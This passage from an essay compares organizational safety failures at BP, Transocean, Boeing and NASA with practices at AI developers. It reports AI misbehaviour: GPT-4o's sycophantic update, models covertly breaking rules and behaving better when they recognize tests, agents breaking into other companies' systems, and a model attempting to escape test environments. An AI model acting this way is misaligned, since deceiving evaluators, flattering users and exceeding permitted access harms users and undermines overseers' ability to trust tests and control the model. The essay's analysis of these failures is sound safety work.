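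BP's own staff had also warned it. In 2004, three of its engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published lessons from earlier accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They wrote that counts of days away from work were a poor guide to process safety and recommended specific measures for major hazards, but BP kept the old measure in its bonus plan.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces US workplace safety rules, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had visited Texas City mainly in response to deaths. After the explosion, it found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, then the agency's largest fine.

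### What BP's leaders believed

At the board's urging, BP paid for an outside review led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety, and noted that other companies used the same measure. But it did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

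The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded more bluntly that cost-cutting and pressure from BP's executives had impaired safety. In 1999, BP ordered its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25 percent. One refinery head considered this unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, while Texas City came close to the target. In late 2004, executives asked for another 25 percent cut, and the head of Texas City won back less than half of it.

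The two reports are compatible. Executives certainly chose to cut the budget, and the injury rate probably made it easier for them to believe that the cuts were harmless. They could have made the cuts without knowingly trading lives for money. But by 2005 their belief was hard to justify, because they had received several reports that contradicted the injury rate.

Both reports recommended better measures. A leading indicator tracks whether staff are doing the work that prevents accidents, such as inspecting equipment on time. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as leaks. BP could have paid bonuses for both, although staff can manipulate those measures too. Texas City's maintenance system allowed workers to close repair jobs they had not finished, so a bonus for closed jobs might have led workers to close more jobs without doing more repairs.

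### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, paid its executives about two-thirds of their maximum safety bonus for 2010, the year the rig exploded. In its 2011 statement to shareholders, it acknowledged the deaths on the rig but called 2010 its best year for safety, judged by the frequency and potential severity of incidents. After an outcry, the executives gave the money, more than $250,000, to a fund for the victims' families.

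This could happen without anyone falsifying a number. Nine of the eleven dead worked for Transocean. Suppose a company has 20,000 workers and records 0.8 injuries per 100 workers, or 160 a year. Nine deaths would bring the total to 169, an increase of about 6 percent. If injuries on the company's other rigs fell by more than nine, the year would look like an improvement.

Transocean's board could have overruled the formula. The company had withheld executive bonuses for 2009 after four workers died, so it knew that a good injury rate was not enough.

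The bonuses for 2010 came after the blowout and cannot have caused it, but the same kind of measure had shaped how people saw the rig. Executives had come to the Deepwater Horizon to recognize its performance, which included seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That record was good evidence that the crew avoided everyday injuries, but it had little bearing on whether they could interpret a negative pressure test.

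In response to the disaster, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced in October 2010 that safety would be the only basis for performance bonuses in the last quarter of the year. This signaled a change in priorities, but three months is a very short time to measure whether a company has become less likely to have a rare disaster.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

AI developers set measured targets for their products as well as their staff. The scores used in a model's reinforcement learning can combine several signals, such as accuracy, safety and user preferences. Giving one signal more weight weakens the influence of the others, much as paying workers more for output leads them to do less checking.

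On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI said the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can rate whether they enjoyed an answer much more easily than whether it was good for them.

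The company then relied on similar numbers to decide whether to release the update. Its standard tests looked good. Its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared the results, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so they had no score to support their impression. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the A/B tests looked good.

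OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing the update quickly and describing its error in detail. But it did not say in that account whether anyone's pay or performance review depended on the ratings. The account is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI gave too much weight to a proxy measure than that financial targets were the reason.

Later reporting comes closer to showing a commercial target. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that test users given the flattering version of ChatGPT had been more likely to return each day, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Such a goal is ordinary for a consumer product, and there is no evidence that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach it, but it gives staff a reason to prefer the version of a model that people come back to.

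Some customers preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI restored the old one for paying users within days. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Purdue's sales bonuses similarly rewarded prescriptions whether or not they helped the patient.

### Are safety tests proxy measures too?

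Developers also score their models on safety tests. Some tests automatically give a model thousands of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Others give it a task in which it could cheat or hide something, and researchers count how often it does. The scores are a proxy for how safely the model will behave once millions of people use it.

Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry equates good scores on such benchmarks with safety. In their view, safety depends on how a model is used and on the organizations around it, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. They argue by analogy with past disasters and did not measure how developers use the scores.

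A measure can also fail when an organization responds to a bad result by changing the measure. Silicon Valley Bank's own risk model showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

An AI safety test is a better proxy than BP's injury rate in one respect, because researchers design it around the danger they are worried about. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which is a weakness that an injury rate lacks. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, whereas AI developers do not intend their models to recognize tests.

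Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the more likely test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The models did better on transcripts in which an AI system carried out a task on its own, which are often the most important for safety.

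Recognizing a test can change how an AI model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

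Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks, but it recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Researchers would see misbehavior in only 1 percent of tests. If a later model recognized 99 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.1 percent, and the model would seem ten times safer although it behaved no better in real use.

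By 2026, this problem was affecting outside evaluators' work. Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February and saw no openly dangerous behavior. But because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test, Apollo thought the results were of little use as evidence without much more work. Anthropic reported this when it released the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which made testing before release less reliable.

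The tests can still reveal dangerous behavior, since the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened during tests. A model that mentions being tested may behave just as well when it isn't. Tests of what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software, are probably less affected than tests of what it tends to do, although a model could deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Developers can also study real use, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts for other break-ins.

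A good test score helps a company release a model sooner, so people have a reason to train the model until it passes and less reason to ask whether the test still works. BP's executives faced a similar temptation with a falling injury rate. But the main AI developers and evaluators have published much of the evidence against their own tests, while BP kept relying on its injury rate after its engineers had criticized such measures in print.

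### How AI developers pay their staff

The public knows much less about pay at AI developers than at BP. Kroll and colleagues write that the developers' goals reward releases and growth, and that safety reviewers lack the power to stop a launch. This is plausible, but they cite no bonus plans or performance reviews.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's shares and options for that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. By contrast, the nonprofit that then controlled the company paid Sam Altman about $76,000 in 2023. He told the Senate that year that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and the October 2025 restructuring did not give him any. His pay gave him little direct reason to hurry a release, yet OpenAI still shortened its testing. Competition and ambition can evidently create production pressure without a bonus.

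Shares also give employees a different incentive from a bonus for each release. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people who own an asset have a reason to look after it as well as to profit from using it. An employee with shares in an AI developer would lose money if a disaster ruined the company, which should encourage more care than Purdue's bonuses did.

But a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, while a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else. Employees can also sell before the consequences appear. Current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. The value of these shares depends heavily on growth, so most employees probably notice the effect of a delayed release on their shares more than the small chance of a disaster.

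Shares can also discourage people from speaking about risks. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he said the shares had made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it dropped the condition on them after the report.

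After hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. The policy concerns computer security in general, but an AI developer could apply the same idea to its safety framework. Like BP, it would face the problem of choosing a measure that staff could improve only by making people safer.

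AI developers have not published how they weigh safety work against releases when they promote staff, or whether managers earn more for launching on time. The weights in BP's bonus plan became public only because investigators obtained the company's documents after 15 people had died. US rules require listed companies, such as Google's parent company and Meta, to disclose how they pay their top executives, but not how they pay the managers who decide how long a safety test should take.

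## How far do lessons from aircraft, oil wells and drugs apply to AI?

AI developers publish little about their internal decisions, so people often judge them by comparison with companies whose internal records investigators have examined. Two papers from 2026 make this comparison at length. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to drift toward disaster much as NASA did. Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry has ignored what safety researchers know about organizations. Neither group collected evidence from inside an AI developer, so their conclusions depend heavily on how alike the industries are.

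The comparison predates both papers. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) used the 737 MAX to argue that a well-performing AI model is not enough for safety. In *Reflections on safety* (2024), a former spacecraft test engineer drew lessons for AI developers from the Challenger disaster.

### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the work of Vaughan, Dekker and others, and look for them at AI developers.

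| Mechanism | What happens | Their main evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove that it is necessary | Competition among developers and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Reliance on benchmark scores and uneventful releases |
| Structural secrecy | Divided work and reporting lines keep warnings from those who could act | Safety researchers who resigned, saying products came first |
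| Weakened oversight | Overseers lose their independence from the companies | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

Structural secrecy can occur without a cover-up. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved a more powerful MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, although others at the company knew.

The historical half of the paper covers Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators at that reactor had long handled small faults with informal workarounds. When a valve stuck open, their instruments contradicted one another, and their training had not covered that combination of faults. Barkett and colleagues chose these accidents for their detailed records and accept that these cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster, which is the selection problem again. They also cite Sedlar and colleagues (2023),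 who reviewed 33 studies and found the same dynamics in five industries. But those studies applied Vaughan's idea, so the reviewers were likely to find it everywhere.

The evidence from AI is uneven. It is strongest for the claim about oversight, because developers openly write and enforce their own frameworks. It is weakest for the claim about structural secrecy. Jan Leike led the OpenAI team whose treatment he complained about, and Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. Leike's warning had reached the top of the company, so the problem was probably its leaders' priorities rather than a lack of information.

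Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun" and that "consistency is not proof." Resignations and rewritten safety frameworks could mean that developers are becoming careless, or that they are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest distinguishing the two by looking at what comes before each change to a framework. Changes should follow new information about safety if developers are learning, but if they are normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive.

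Two changes fit the second pattern. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a risky model, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But the test is hard to apply, because if some competitor releases an important model every month, every change to a framework will come within a month after a competitor's release, whatever its cause. Jared Kaplan's statement that competition was Anthropic's reason is better evidence than the timing.

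### Six lessons and a rejected question

Kroll and colleagues list six mistakes that organizations keep making. They underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and blame operators when the system fails. At Chernobyl, for instance, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so the reactor could help factories meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift ran the test without recognizing the danger. This is good evidence that organizations can rush without a profit motive.

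The last two mistakes add to Barkett and colleagues' account by showing how the person overseeing a machine can be blamed for its failure. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognize a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car while it did nearly all the driving. Kroll and colleagues expect hospitals to similarly blame nurses who don't notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong medicine.

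Their historical examples are well documented, but their account of AI companies consists mostly of short descriptions such as "shipping beats mitigation." They cite some evidence from inside technology companies. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company had ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. In research by Rakova and colleagues (2021), people working on responsible AI said that their employers' incentives hindered their work. Both concern the industry before the current race to build AI agents.

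More controversially, Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, including whether a future system could threaten humanity's survival. They think these questions distract from present harms and from how accidents really happen, through the interaction of machines, people and institutions. They also don't accept that surprising behavior makes AI fundamentally new, since older technology can behave unexpectedly too. On one space shuttle mission, a crack in a circuit made a diode behave like a capacitor, and each control module then interpreted the sensors differently.

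This argument helps in analyzing a risk but not in judging its size, because a disaster that arises from people, incentives and software together could still be enormous. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI had isolated its test badly, which is the kind of organizational failure that Kroll and colleagues describe. But that failure was dangerous only because the agents could break into another company, which nobody had told them to do.

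### No long record and no settled standard

Vaughan could show that NASA had normalized deviance because NASA had design standards to deviate from, whereas AI developers have few. Barkett and colleagues point out that where there is no mature standard, common practice becomes the baseline. This makes it harder to prove that a developer is drifting toward weaker safety, since nobody has agreed how long a safety test should take. It probably also makes drift easier, because a week of testing can become normal without anyone breaking a rule.

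AI developers also lack a long accident record. Engineers in older industries estimate risk partly from statistics on past failures and investigations of near misses, as MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) explains. With few failures to count, AI developers may be tempted to rely on the number of successes.

If each launch has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance that n launches in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger disaster, and (1 − p)²⁴ falls below 5 percent only when p is above about 12 percent. Those 24 safe flights were therefore compatible with a very dangerous spacecraft. *Reflections on safety* reports that NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. The program ended with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. At that rate, 24 safe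 flights in a row would happen about 70 percent of the time.

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. By the same calculation, 12 launches without a disaster rule out only a risk above 22 percent per launch. The true risk was probably far lower, but 12 launches are too few to show that. Each new model also differs from the last, so past successes are even weaker evidence than they were for the shuttle.

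### Faster releases and faster repairs

Boeing took more than five years to get the 737 MAX from launch to FAA approval, while Robinson's 12 launches came in three and a half years, or about one every three and a half months. Such frequent launches leave much less time for testing, but they also let a developer fix its mistakes quickly. Within three days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update that flattered users, whereas the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

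OpenAI relies on this advantage in what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson told NPR that this worked well for chatbots but that agents, which act in the world, need far more rigor (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures." An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*).

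Robinson seems right that a company can learn from a mistake only if people can recover from it. People can often recover from a chatbot's bad advice, but nobody can undo the theft of private information or an attack on a water system.

### Harm that is hard to trace

After the Alaska Airlines crash, investigators could recover the worn screw and measure it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are harder to see, and that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or just normal. They argue that this makes the danger worse, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. The same difficulty also makes their theory harder to test.

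OxyContin is a better guide here than the 737 MAX. Its victims died separately, over many years, and often after taking other drugs, so researchers struggled to measure how much its marketing had contributed. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly more isolated or deluded might leave even less evidence. Its developer would also avoid the sudden loss of customers and higher insurance premiums that an airline can face after a crash.

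When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, however, the evidence may be better than in most industries. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents. Kroll and colleagues note that software is easier to trace than many other products, because programmers' tools automatically record every version. But software teams are much less careful about recording why they changed goals or requirements. Investigators may therefore find it easier to learn what a model did than why the company released it.

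### Withdrawing a dangerous model

Most of the best-known AI models run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can switch a model off for everybody at once. No aircraft maker or drug company can withdraw a product so easily. But some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download, and they can't take these back. Authorities could ground the 737 MAX, but people can keep using a downloaded model after its developer discovers that it is dangerous, and can remove its safeguards.

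Lessons from older industries are therefore too pessimistic about hosted models and too optimistic about open ones. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* makes a related point about nuclear power, whose facilities are much harder to hide than model weights. Inspectors can visit every reactor in a country but cannot find every copy of a model's weights. If a thief copied a hosted model, its developer would have no control over that copy either.

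### Companies that sell themselves on safety

Unlike Boeing, BP and Purdue, OpenAI and Anthropic were presented as safety projects from the start. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk presented OpenAI in 2015 as a more responsible alternative to Google, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused developer. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

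The best reason to expect AI developers to do better than aircraft, oil and drug companies is probably that their researchers publish evidence that their own safety tests are unreliable, and some resign publicly when they are worried. But a company that sells itself on safety has a reason to exaggerate how safe its products are, and Purdue also told customers that its product was safer than its rivals'.

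It is hard to check how much the commitment affects daily work. The research firm Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this was an undercount but declined to give their own figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that 8 of 12 companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. Those scores measure only companies' written promises, not their employees' behavior.

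### Pressure that money does not relieve

The pressure on AI developers comes mostly from rivalry and growth targets, not from a shortage of cash, as it did at Boeing and BP. The difference is that a careful AI developer can lose to a careless one. Airbus also had to get its aircraft certified, so Boeing could not argue that extra checks would make it lose customers to a company that skipped them. AI developers make this argument about each other. Barkett and colleagues think the rivalry has few precedents outside wartime, but they do not measure it, and they admit that they treat competition between companies and competition between countries as the same thing. Still, rules that bind only one developer or one country would plausibly work less well than the FAA's do.

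### Would borrowed safety practices become a ritual?

Some organizations run dangerous operations for decades with few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations, and the standard examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants. Their staff investigate small failures as if they were large ones, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank.

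In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), the blogger Raemon asked whether AI companies could copy high-reliability organizations. He found several of the principles sensible but noted that these organizations repeat roughly the same task and usually learn about mistakes quickly. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes every day, while an AI researcher tries something new and may not discover an error for months. Raemon thought the design of new aircraft might be a better model for AI research. He also described a hospital program that reported cutting serious safety events to zero over nine years, but he doubted the figure because it depended on what counted as a departure from standard care.

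Critics of copying other industries' safety procedures fear that the result would be an empty ritual. A checklist works when people already know what can go wrong. If a research company adopts procedures written for familiar dangers, its staff may fill in forms that teach them nothing and then start skipping steps. The borrowed procedures would then cause the normalization of deviance, in which people become used to breaking safety rules. Kroll and colleagues share part of this worry, citing experiments in which appointing someone to argue against the group had little effect when the others knew the dissent was not sincere.

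Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes a deeper objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). He previously worked beside engineers who built a sensor to operate inside the sun's corona. They knew exactly what it should measure and in what conditions, modeled how each part affected the whole, and compared the model's predictions with detailed test results. The sensor worked the first time. But Byrnes asks how anyone could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, since its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

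Byrnes still thinks engineering practice matters for AI. He thinks an AI powerful enough to take control would also have to work the first time, so this degree of understanding is the "bare minimum," and that nobody is close to it. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" made by otherwise smart people. One commenter suggested specifying only the outcomes to prevent, much as an engineer might require that a machine never be outdoors in a thunderstorm. Kroll and colleagues recommend a similar approach, but leave open whether it would work for AI. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even a simple prohibition such as "don't break the law."

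His objection is much stronger for future systems than for today's. OpenAI could have isolated its tests properly without a theory of intelligence. Robinson's airport comparison is about this kind of mistake. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box, he told NPR, other safeguards keep the error from causing a crash.

The record of the US Navy's SUBSAFE program also supports strict procedures. The Navy created the program after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963, 16 submarines sank outside combat, but no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk since. Schedule pressure had kept the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, from being certified. But nobody has established why the Scorpion sank, and submarines also improved in other ways. SUBSAFE also deals mainly with flooding, which engineers understand far better than they understand AI.

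Kroll and colleagues take an example from software, site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. A company that aims to be available 99.9 percent of the time allows itself about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service uses up that allowance, its engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterward. The limit works because leaders accept it before they know which launch it will delay.

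An AI developer could set a similar limit on, for example, how often a model tries to escape a closed test environment. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attempted this in 1.5 percent of test runs. But an internet company has its own reason to keep its limit, because it loses customers whenever its service fails. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside the company. The rate of escape attempts would also be another proxy measure, and a model that recognized the test could make the rate look better than it was.

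Another borrowed practice is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found that a Google DeepMind safety case lacked evidence about the company's own processes. Writing a safety case therefore does not guarantee that the evidence is adequate, but it did give the reviewers something specific to criticize.

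Others want AI developers to inspect one another, as American nuclear plants do through INPO. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an op-ed by a member of INPO's advisory board, warns that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing." It also predicts that developers will be reluctant to lend their best engineers or reveal their secrets.

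The accident at Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear company. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science, which argues that a failure at one AI developer would likewise hurt the others. Events in 2026 only weakly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, yet Anthropic's listing in November raised a record sum and OpenAI increased its revenue forecast. Unless a failure at one developer costs the others money, developers have much less reason to police each other than nuclear plant owners had after Three Mile Island.
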